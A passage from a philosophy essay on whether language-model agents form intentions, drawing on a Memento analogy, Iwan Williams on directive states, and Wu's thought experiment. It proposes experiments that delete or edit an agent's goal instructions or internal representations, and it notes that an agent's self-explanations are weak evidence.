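It is also unclear where to look for the intention. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to keep track of what he is doing. Leonard forms an intention when he reads a note, but the note itself isn't one. Likewise, the instruction in an agent's context is only a note, and the internal activity it produces is the better candidate for an intention. In an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, Iwan Williams,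 a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, discusses whether language models have states that resemble intentions rather than beliefs. He considers whether a state has a *directive* function, which is roughly the function of bringing something about and not just describing how things are.

Researchers could look for such a state with a version of Wu's thought experiment about erasing an intention, deleting the instruction halfway through a task. If the agent carried on, it might have kept the goal in its own notes, or it might just be continuing a pattern. They could test this by changing the goal in the notes and seeing whether the agent's behavior changed too. The case that the agent acts intentionally would be stronger if they could also find internal activity that represents the goal throughout the task, and redirect the agent by editing only that activity.

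On the subject reading, a sensible answer from the agent about what it is doing and why would be weak evidence of intentional action. Human writing includes many people's explanations of their own actions, so a model trained on it could produce a plausible reason for almost anything. Wu holds that a person's intention informs both her action and her report of it, so it would be stronger evidence if editing one internal state changed both what the agent did and the reason it gave.
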